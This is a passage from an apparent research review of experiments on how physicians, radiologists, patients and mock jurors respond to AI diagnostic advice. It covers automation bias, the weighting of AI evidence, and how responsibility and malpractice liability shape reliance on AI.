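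Poor prompting is a more plausible explanation. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they entered the full text of each case with a prompt they had refined over several attempts. The physicians had no training in prompting and could ask whatever they liked. A physician who typed a brief question about one symptom would have received worse advice than the model could give. The 92 per cent score may therefore overstate the quality of the advice physicians saw, and some of the gap between 76 and 92 per cent could be due to worse advice rather than physicians rejecting good advice. In the third trial, a facilitator showed clinicians how to paste in the whole case.

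Training physicians to use AI doesn't completely close the gap between their performance with it and the AI's performance alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which all the physicians had received such training, which lasted 20 hours according to LUMS, the study leader's university. Those with access to a chatbot scored 71.4 per cent, and those without it scored 42.6 per cent. The AI alone still outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points.

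The gain was much larger than in the American trials, but the training may not be the reason. Both groups had received it, so the trial measures the effect of giving trained physicians access to AI. Physicians working without AI also scored far lower than their American counterparts, which left more mistakes for the AI to correct. LUMS reports that physicians beat the AI in 31 per cent of cases, often because the AI had missed warning signs or details of the patient's circumstances. Synergy would therefore have been possible if physicians had deferred to the AI in the right cases.

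| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, diagnosis, open chat (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| US, management, open chat | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| US, diagnosis, AI goes first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| US, diagnosis, AI goes second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Pakistan, diagnosis, trained doctors | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |

Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the workflow. Doctors without AI scored about the same in both US diagnostic trials, and the AI alone also scored about the same in both, so the improvement probably did not come from better doctors or better AI. But the new design changed both the prompt and the presentation of the advice, so the trial cannot separate their effects. To separate them, researchers would have to give some doctors an open chat window and others a ready-made analysis of the same case.

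The order of the two opinions did not significantly affect overall scores, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians also deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. Deferring more improves scores when the AI is more accurate than the doctor, as it was in this trial.

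The AI was also less independent when it went second. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had received the clinician's answers, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. This happened even though the AI had been instructed to disregard those answers. A doctor could easily mistake such agreement for an independent second opinion.

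The two American diagnostic trials provide the important comparison for the plateau claim. Doctors with AI scored 76 per cent in one and 82 to 85 per cent in the other, although the AI alone did no better in the second trial than in the first. If the change in workflow or prompting caused that rise, the low score in 2023 reflected a limit of how doctors used the AI in that trial, as the weak version of the claim predicts. None of these trials gave similar doctors a weaker and a stronger model, so they do not show whether gains taper off as AI improves.

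### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimated probability of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI's estimate appeared on the screen, so prompting cannot explain the results. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

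The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent, but they became no more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and these effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4 per cent.

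Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own even though both came partly from the same X-ray. The second error is a form of the correlation neglect in Amin and colleagues' model. The fitted equation is easiest to follow in odds, where a probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25:

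Revised odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if the patient does not. A perfect reasoner would use an exponent of 1 for both terms and count only the evidence from the AI that they did not already have.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent and the AI's prediction, taken alone, has a strength of 8. If all of the AI's evidence is new to her, she should raise her estimate to 67 per cent. If the AI has only detected a shadow she has already taken into account, she should stay at 20 per cent. The equation gives an estimate of about 34 per cent in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

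Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make its advice harmful, because the radiologist still revises her estimate in the right direction, though not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can make the advice harmful. In 22.5 per cent of the readings analysed, someone who ignored it would have revised her estimate in the wrong direction, and the radiologists' accuracy did fall in those cases. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore not be enough, because they could still ignore the overlap.

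Open distrust was also uncommon. Before starting, the radiologists saw data on the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its predictions. Afterwards, only 16 per cent said it was inaccurate, and 13 per cent said it was unlikely to help in practice. Paying a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, even though fear of legal liability might make them reluctant to rule out disease. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* found the same underweighting in an experiment where the AI gave qualitative advice instead of a probability.

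From these results, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an organisation should send most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. If missing a disease is very harmful, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases. The calculation assumes that radiologists will keep making both errors. If they combined the evidence correctly, it would be better to give them AI advice in many more cases. The AI, an image classifier published in 2019, also could not explain its predictions.

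Explanations helped radiologists in a more recent experiment. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats:

| Advice from GPT-4 | Accuracy of the advice | Doctors' gain over no AI (95% interval) |
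|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning therefore raised doctors' accuracy by about 7 points more than a bare diagnosis did, a better result than Haag's meta-analysis of mostly older explanation techniques would suggest. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its advice 5 points more accurate on these cases, so part of the doctors' gain may have come from better diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and the length of the AI's and the doctors' answers, the gain over no AI fell to 4.6 points.

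### What doctors do with wrong advice

In Pakistan in 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong AI advice misleads doctors (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They gave 44 physicians six vignettes with diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which the physicians could consult or ignore. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

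Physicians offered only sound AI recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, and those offered some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with flawed advice, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the AI, which means many physicians chose to read the advice that misled them.

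The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that partly wrong advice is worse than none. The paper attributes the lower scores to automation bias, but the scores do not measure how carefully physicians checked the advice. An AI system that makes serious errors in half its cases would be much worse than the one the physicians had trained with.

Doctors may lose a good deal of a chatbot's value when they have to draw out its advice themselves. The group given sound, ready-made recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, while the physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial, who used a chatbot themselves, scored 71.4 per cent. Both trials used GPT-4o and physicians with the same amount of training, but the participants were different, so the 13-point difference is suggestive at most.

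*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes a comparison without AI. Clinicians chose the right treatment in 62 per cent of cases on their own, 50 per cent when they saw inaccurate AI predictions, and 55 per cent when the system withheld those predictions. Withholding them recovered some of the loss but also led clinicians to miss more patients who needed treatment. This increase appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice before. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

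Experience partly protects doctors from being misled by incorrect AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with a suggested rating from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was incorrect. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The paper also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it had the AI label, so the problem is not limited to advice from machines.

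These results fit with the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight, because doctors who can't reliably tell correct advice from incorrect advice can both follow wrong advice and reject correct advice. One trial suggests a way to help doctors tell them apart. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians with training in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of how accurate the recommendation was. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half.

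The ratings averaged the judgements of three other language models, so these physicians had extra evidence as well as a warning to be careful. That may be why the method worked where an AI system's own confidence often fails. It works only if the other models can spot the error, and inserted errors may be easier to spot than those a model makes itself.

### Patients using chatbots on their own

Patients have more trouble than doctors getting good advice from a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group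 used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 35 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 45 per cent, no better than the control group.

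Accuracy was lost at two points in the conversations. First, participants often left out important details, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of conversations. Second, when a model did mention one, many participants did not include it in their answer, often because the model had listed several conditions and they could not tell which one fitted. On those figures, roughly half of the loss occurred before the participant received any good advice. A model that asked the right questions could recover that half even if people judged its answers no better.

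The study used models from 2024, and its participants were imagining their symptoms, so they may have described them less fully than someone who was ill. But when the researchers had a language model play the patient, it did better than the real participants, so developers who test medical chatbots on simulated patients could overestimate how much the chatbots help people.

### What vignettes leave out

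Vignettes leave out much of a doctor's work. Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of the cases, so the trial did not test interviewing a patient or deciding what to examine. The AI's high scores also depended on this preparation. Everett and colleagues add that language models learn from texts that include structured cases, which may give them an advantage on vignettes that they would not have in a clinic. Both trials used the same six cases, which are a very small sample of medicine.

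Vignettes also give little evidence of how often doctors would consult AI at work. Doctors in a trial have an hour set aside, a fee and a chatbot already open, whereas doctors in a clinic may have a full waiting room and no time to type in a case. They also have to answer for any mistake, a pressure that researchers study separately, in experiments with mock juries and responsibility rules. Vignette answers are marked against a grading scheme, and a higher score does not show that a patient would recover sooner.

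*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the doctor was still asking questions. A 2026 study in *Science* found that OpenAI's o1 model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67 per cent of early emergency-room cases, compared with about 50 to 55 per cent for physicians (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*). This is evidence that AI can outperform doctors early in a case, but not that doctors would take its advice.

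Doctors may be less easily influenced in actual care than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. When the researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used it, they did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments, but it is equally consistent with the assessments having had no effect on doctors' decisions.

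### Breast screening in Sweden and primary care in Kenya

The largest trial in routine care found a clear benefit, but the AI did more than advise. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports results for about 106,000 Swedish women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could see the score and marks on suspicious areas.

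Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Interim results had shown that using AI reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. The AI's score determined how each mammogram was read, so radiologists did not have to choose to consult it. Under the trial protocol, they were also asked to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, which made the AI's recommendation the default for that group.

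The clinic had therefore let the AI decide whether a second radiologist was needed, while radiologists still decided whom to recall. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from radiologists taking the AI's advice and how much came from focusing their attention on the riskiest images. It does show that an organisation can get more accurate decisions from AI without first making people better at judging each piece of advice.

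Detecting more cancers does not necessarily prevent more deaths, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test, since they include those that screening missed. They were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

In a study in Kenya, an AI system advised clinicians, who made every decision themselves. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, a primary-care company that worked with OpenAI on the project. The system, based on GPT-4o, ran in the background of the electronic record and checked what clinicians entered, so they did not need to write a prompt or decide when to ask for help. It showed green if it found no concerns, yellow for an optional suggestion and red for a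 possible serious problem. Clinicians had to look at red alerts before continuing.

As well as providing the software, Penda had managers and colleagues explain to clinicians why it was useful, coach them and give them feedback on how they responded to its alerts, with the aim of changing their behaviour. Among clinicians with the software, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from more than a third to about a fifth during the study. Physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found that these clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than clinicians without the software.

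About 4 per cent of patients in each group said they were no better eight days later, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover within days whatever the clinician does, so even a useful reduction in errors would be hard to detect this way. Of the four things people call adoption, Penda had increased access, consultation and changed decisions, but a study of this size and length could not establish whether outcomes had improved.

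## Experiments on responsibility, blame and legal liability

Professionals can get into trouble for following AI advice that turns out to be wrong, or for ignoring advice that turns out to be right. Fear of the first is a common explanation for slow adoption, and some legal scholars expect malpractice law, which lets patients sue over negligent care, to discourage doctors from relying on AI. To find out which risk affects decisions more, some researchers give decision-makers different responsibilities and record what they do. Others ask people to judge a decision that ended badly.

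### Blame for following and blame for overriding

A patient could blame the dermatologist for changing a correct diagnosis because of the software, and fear of this should make her accept its advice less often. But a patient could also blame her for dismissing a correct warning that is still on record, and fear of that should make her accept the software's advice more often.

The direction could matter a good deal. In the earlier example with software that is 90 per cent accurate, accepting 20 percentage points more of its advice, right or wrong, raised her accuracy from 0.778 to 0.818, while accepting 20 points less would lower it from 0.778 to 0.738.

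Mansi and Riedl (2025) write in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* that physicians may hesitate to use their own judgement if they expect to be liable for disregarding an AI system, but may ignore its advice altogether if they expect to be liable whatever they do with it. Mansi and Riedl interviewed 10 physicians, who worried that doctors in a busy hospital would default to the AI's answer. The physicians also did not know how their usual legal precautions, such as careful record-keeping, would need to change.

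Ten interviews are too few to show how common either fear is. Mansi and Riedl also cite research in which physicians misjudged their legal risk and policy changes did not alter how much risk they felt they faced. Doctors could therefore keep avoiding AI, or deferring to it, because they fear a legal risk that is actually very small.

### Accountability for accuracy

The first experiments on accountability and automation bias came from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the basic task. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to keep a marker on a moving target and respond when gauge readings entered a danger zone. Half had an automated aid that signalled when to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right.

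The aid failed to give an alert on six occasions. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these events, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. The students thought the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94, so excessive trust does not explain these errors. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for students without it.

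Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability would reduce errors caused by automation bias. Participants made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those accountable for other aspects of the task did not see the same reduction. Accountability may direct people's attention towards whatever they expect to discuss afterwards. For example, a doctor who expects questions about how many patients she saw has little extra reason to check the software.

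The results for professionals were less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights and made some of them accountable. This had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for every flight. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this may be because conscientious people are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

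Accountability may be most useful when advice is poor. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable. If the same is true of modern AI, accountability would help less as AI improves, because there would be fewer errors to catch.

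### A reminder of responsibility in hiring

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) found that a reminder of legal responsibility had no clear effect. They asked 93 people, nine in ten of them full-time students, to act as recruiters. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants chose five for each. The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings. For example, the dashboard underrated one applicant because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find the errors only by opening pages with more information about the applicants.

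One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that checking the ratings was essential. The responsibility group read instead that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that the decision was theirs, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Instructions | Detailed pages opened (first job) | Correct choices out of 5 (first job) | Correct choices out of 5 (second job) |
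|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

People given the reminder felt more responsible (3.5 on a five-point scale) than those given basic instructions (2.6), but they did not check significantly more. The warning about errors significantly increased checking on some measures, although it did not lead to significantly better choices. Participants who checked more tended to choose better, but most people were already choosing at least four of the five right applicants, so there was little room for improvement.

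The sample was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The reminder's effect could have been anywhere from about four fewer detailed pages opened to about eight more, a range that includes the warning's effect of seven. Kupfer and colleagues suggest another explanation, citing research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they decided rather than for the outcome. Their reminder mixed the two by stressing responsibility for the decision and telling participants to expect questions about their reasoning.

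An employer who warns people, rather than only telling them they are responsible, lets them know what to look for. Someone who feels responsible but assumes the dashboard is accurate may see no reason to open another page.

### Sharing responsibility for a diagnosis

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) varied how responsibility was allocated in an online experiment with 96 licensed hospital physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from the national medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave a first diagnosis, saw a diagnosis and reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer if the two differed.

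Liu and Wu assigned 24 physicians to each of four arms. A control group received no statement about responsibility. The other three groups read a statement of how responsibility was divided between the physician and the AI's developers, and saw a matching prompt during each case. Under full responsibility, the physician alone was accountable. Under equal responsibility, the physician and developers shared accountability equally. Under dynamic responsibility, the system reminded physicians of their accountability when they disagreed with the AI.

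| Arrangement | Final accuracy | Difference from control (95% interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | – | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.004 (−0.089 to 0.098) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | −0.096 (−0.199 to 0.007) | 0.383 |
| Cues at points of disagreement | 0.717 | 0.125 (0.043 to 0.207) | 0.040 |

Cues at points of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, or about one extra correct diagnosis in every eight cases. Physicians in that arm also had the best match between their confidence and their accuracy. Equal sharing made this match much worse. It also seems to have lowered accuracy, but the drop was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.07).

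Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Those in the control group probably assumed that they were responsible, as they would be in a hospital, so the statement may not have changed what physicians believed. But the study included so few physicians that an effect of nine percentage points in either direction would also fit the data.

Physicians changed their diagnoses more often under equal sharing and under the cues than in the other two arms. This partly supports the common claim, since physicians followed AI more readily when they no longer carried all the responsibility. But the extra changes seem to have improved accuracy only in the arm with cues. First diagnoses were about equally accurate in all four arms, so physicians under equal sharing probably accepted more of the wrong advice, and those with cues more of the right advice. Liu and Wu do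 not report the separate rates for right and wrong advice that would settle the question.

Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less vigilant, just as people in groups sometimes make less effort when they expect others to do the work. They did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, so this is a guess. If they are right, relieving people of responsibility makes them more likely to follow AI advice but worse at telling good advice from bad.

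The cues could also have worked for a reason unrelated to responsibility. A message that appears at the moment of disagreement makes people stop and look again. A neutral request to reread the case might have worked as well, but the study had no arm to test this. Physicians might also start to ignore the cues after seeing them hundreds of times.

The cases were simulated, so no physician risked harming a patient or being sued. Liu and Wu filed their analysis plan before collecting data but entered the study in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. The result needs to be tested in a larger trial in a working hospital, but it is the most direct evidence that people using the same AI can make quite different decisions depending on how their organisation assigns responsibility.

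### How potential jurors judge a doctor's choice

In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested the legal scholars' prediction on potential jurors. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that they asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had consulted AI before choosing a treatment that harmed the patient. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the recommendation than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, the doctor's choice made no clear difference to their judgement.

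*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while in the United States a lay jury usually decides. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after a doctor gave her either the standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. They rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

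| AI's recommendation and doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

A doctor who rejects the AI's advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice, so that row combines two effects. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates them. Among US adults, following the AI's advice added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.29 points whether or not the AI had recommended it.

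When the AI recommends something unusual, these two effects work against each other. The doctor gains 0.42 points by following the AI and loses 0.29 by departing from standard care, which leaves a difference of 0.13 that could be due to chance. So jurors with these views would give doctors little legal reason either to accept or to reject unusual advice. Better AI may have most to offer through unusual recommendations, since one that matches normal practice often tells a doctor to do what she would have done anyway.

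German physicians rated accepting the non-standard dose as highly as accepting the standard one, and they were more lenient overall. If court-appointed experts think the same way, doctors in Germany face little legal risk from following AI advice. However, the physicians in the sample came from four academic hospitals and may have known less about malpractice cases than court-appointed experts do.

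These differences were all less than one point on a seven-point scale, and the average rating was above the midpoint in every condition. The experiment also tested only one case, in which the hospital already used the AI routinely. Participants might be less forgiving of a doctor who consulted a chatbot on her own phone.

### When a radiologist overrides a correct warning

The penalty for contradicting AI is clearer when the AI was right. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a mock-jury study published in March 2026 by Bernstein, Baird and colleagues. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. An AI system had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal.

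In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75 per cent of participants said the radiologist who read it once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 per cent for the one who read it twice. If the two groups were of equal size, the true difference probably lies between about 11 and 33 percentage points. Both radiologists made the same mistake, so participants were judging how the radiologist reached the decision as well as whether it was right.

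The two versions differ in both the number and order of readings, so the study cannot show whether the radiologist was treated more leniently for reading the scan independently first or simply for reading it twice. This matters for hospitals because reading every scan twice takes time, and a workflow that improves diagnosis could be worse for a doctor's legal position. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored higher on final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered before seeing it.

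According to Penn State, an earlier study by the same team, from 2025, used the same brain-bleed case and found that mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the bleed. Together these studies suggest that agreeing with AI can lower a doctor's risk of being held liable and disagreeing can raise it. Baird argues that this gives radiologists a reason not to disagree, and that patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests.

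These results support the assumption in McLaughlin and Spiess's model that a mistake made against a recommendation carries an extra penalty.

In the earlier work, mock jurors who knew how often the AI made mistakes were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Telling juries the error rate may therefore help. Suppose, for example, that 2 per cent of scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Only about 27 per cent of its flags are then correct, so a radiologist who dismisses a typical flag is usually right. A jury sees only a case in which dismissing the flag led to disaster, and may assume that every flag should have been believed if it does not know the error rate.

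### Punishing people who follow bad advice

Participants in the juror experiments gave opinions at no cost to themselves, but those in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) had to pay if they wanted to punish someone. First, a group of decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some had read advice from GPT-4 or another person, which recommended either the selfish or the generous option. A further 633 US adults then learned what the decision-makers had chosen and what kind of advice they had received. These adults could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

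| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Be selfish, from AI | 4.33 |
| Be selfish, from a person | 4.35 |
| Be generous, from AI | 6.03 |
| Be generous, from a person | 6.21 |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about an eighth. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Participants even punished generous people slightly more if they had been advised to be selfish, which suggests that participants objected to defying advice as such, although the choice itself mattered far more.

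Participants also divided responsibility between decision-maker and adviser on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant an equal share and lower scores put more on the decision-maker. The average was 27. When a selfish decision-maker had followed advice, participants assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser (38) than to an AI (36). The punishments did not reflect this difference, perhaps because participants could punish only the decision-maker.

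AI advice therefore partly excused the people who followed it, about as much as human advice did. This counts against the idea that people are blamed more for listening to a machine than to a person. But the choice was about fairness and had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show how people would treat a professional who accepted a factual error.

### Blame for using AI at all

The evidence that accountability discourages AI use is stronger for organisations than for individual doctors. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people to react to cases where medical care had injured a patient. Participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when a human physician had acted alone. They also said they would be more likely to complain and take legal action.

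Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* reports that participants' reactions depended on the doctor's role. The researchers compared AI that did most of the work under light oversight, AI that produced an answer for a doctor to review, and AI whose output the doctor combined with an independent assessment. Participants held the hospital least responsible, and were least likely to say they would complain, when the doctor had made an independent assessment. Like the mock jurors in the brain-bleed study, they seem to have wanted evidence that a doctor had thought about the case independently.

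These results don't conflict with those of Tobia and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Choi and colleagues compared care that involved AI with care that did not, and asked about the hospital. Tobia and colleagues assumed that the hospital already had the AI, and asked about a doctor who accepted or rejected its advice. A hospital might therefore hesitate to buy AI for fear of complaints, but once it has the AI, its doctors might feel pressure to follow the advice.

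Colleagues can also penalise people for using AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI*, report four experiments with about 4,400 people. Participants expected others to see them as less competent and motivated if they used AI at work, and people who evaluated AI users did rate them lower on both. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, report 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, and those exposed by someone else were trusted even less.

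This kind of penalty could make people consult AI less often, especially optional tools such as chatbots. It is less likely to affect a dermatologist whose clinic runs the software on every image, because others can't infer anything about her from its use. Workers can also hide their use, in which case the penalty reduces disclosure without changing decisions. Managers would then find it harder to tell which decisions AI had influenced.

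Blame and legal liability can therefore discourage or encourage reliance on AI, depending on the decision. Public and social blame can discourage a hospital from buying AI or a worker from openly using it. But once the AI's advice is on record, the juror experiments suggest that a doctor takes a greater legal risk by overriding it than by following it, at least when it recommends standard care or correctly warns of danger. The experiments on decision-makers do not show that responsibility alone makes people reject AI. They suggest that the effect of responsibility on accuracy depends on what people must answer for and when someone reminds them of it.

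### Why mock jurors are not courts

A mock juror reads a short summary and gives an individual opinion within minutes. Real jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides and discuss the case before reaching a verdict, and either could weaken or strengthen a first impression. Besides showing that the doctor was careless, a patient must usually prove that the carelessness caused the injury, which Tacconelli and colleagues told their participants to assume.

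Penn State notes that most malpractice cases settle out of public view and that the rest take years. For that reason, the researchers used a hypothetical case, and nobody can yet compare their percentages with a reasonable number of real verdicts. The outcome of a real dispute may depend on what an insurer is willing to pay, and statutes or insurance terms can determine who bears the cost before any juror hears the facts.

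All the malpractice experiments also begin with a patient who has already been harmed. As Tacconelli and colleagues point out, a doctor's legal risk depends both on how likely harm is and on how likely a court is to blame her for it. If following the AI cut the chance of serious harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, her overall risk of being found liable would fall by a quarter, even if jurors were 50 per cent more likely to blame her when harm occurred. More accurate AI could therefore reduce the legal risk of following its advice even if public attitudes stayed the same.

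These experiments measure how people judge doctors, but doctors may not know the results. Tacconelli and colleagues expect malpractice norms to reach doctors mainly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' demands. A dermatologist whose hospital tells her to document every override may start to follow the software more often, regardless of how a jury would have judged her. Field records, including those of judges who must explain their decisions to voters, can show whether people respond this way.

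## Court and public agency records

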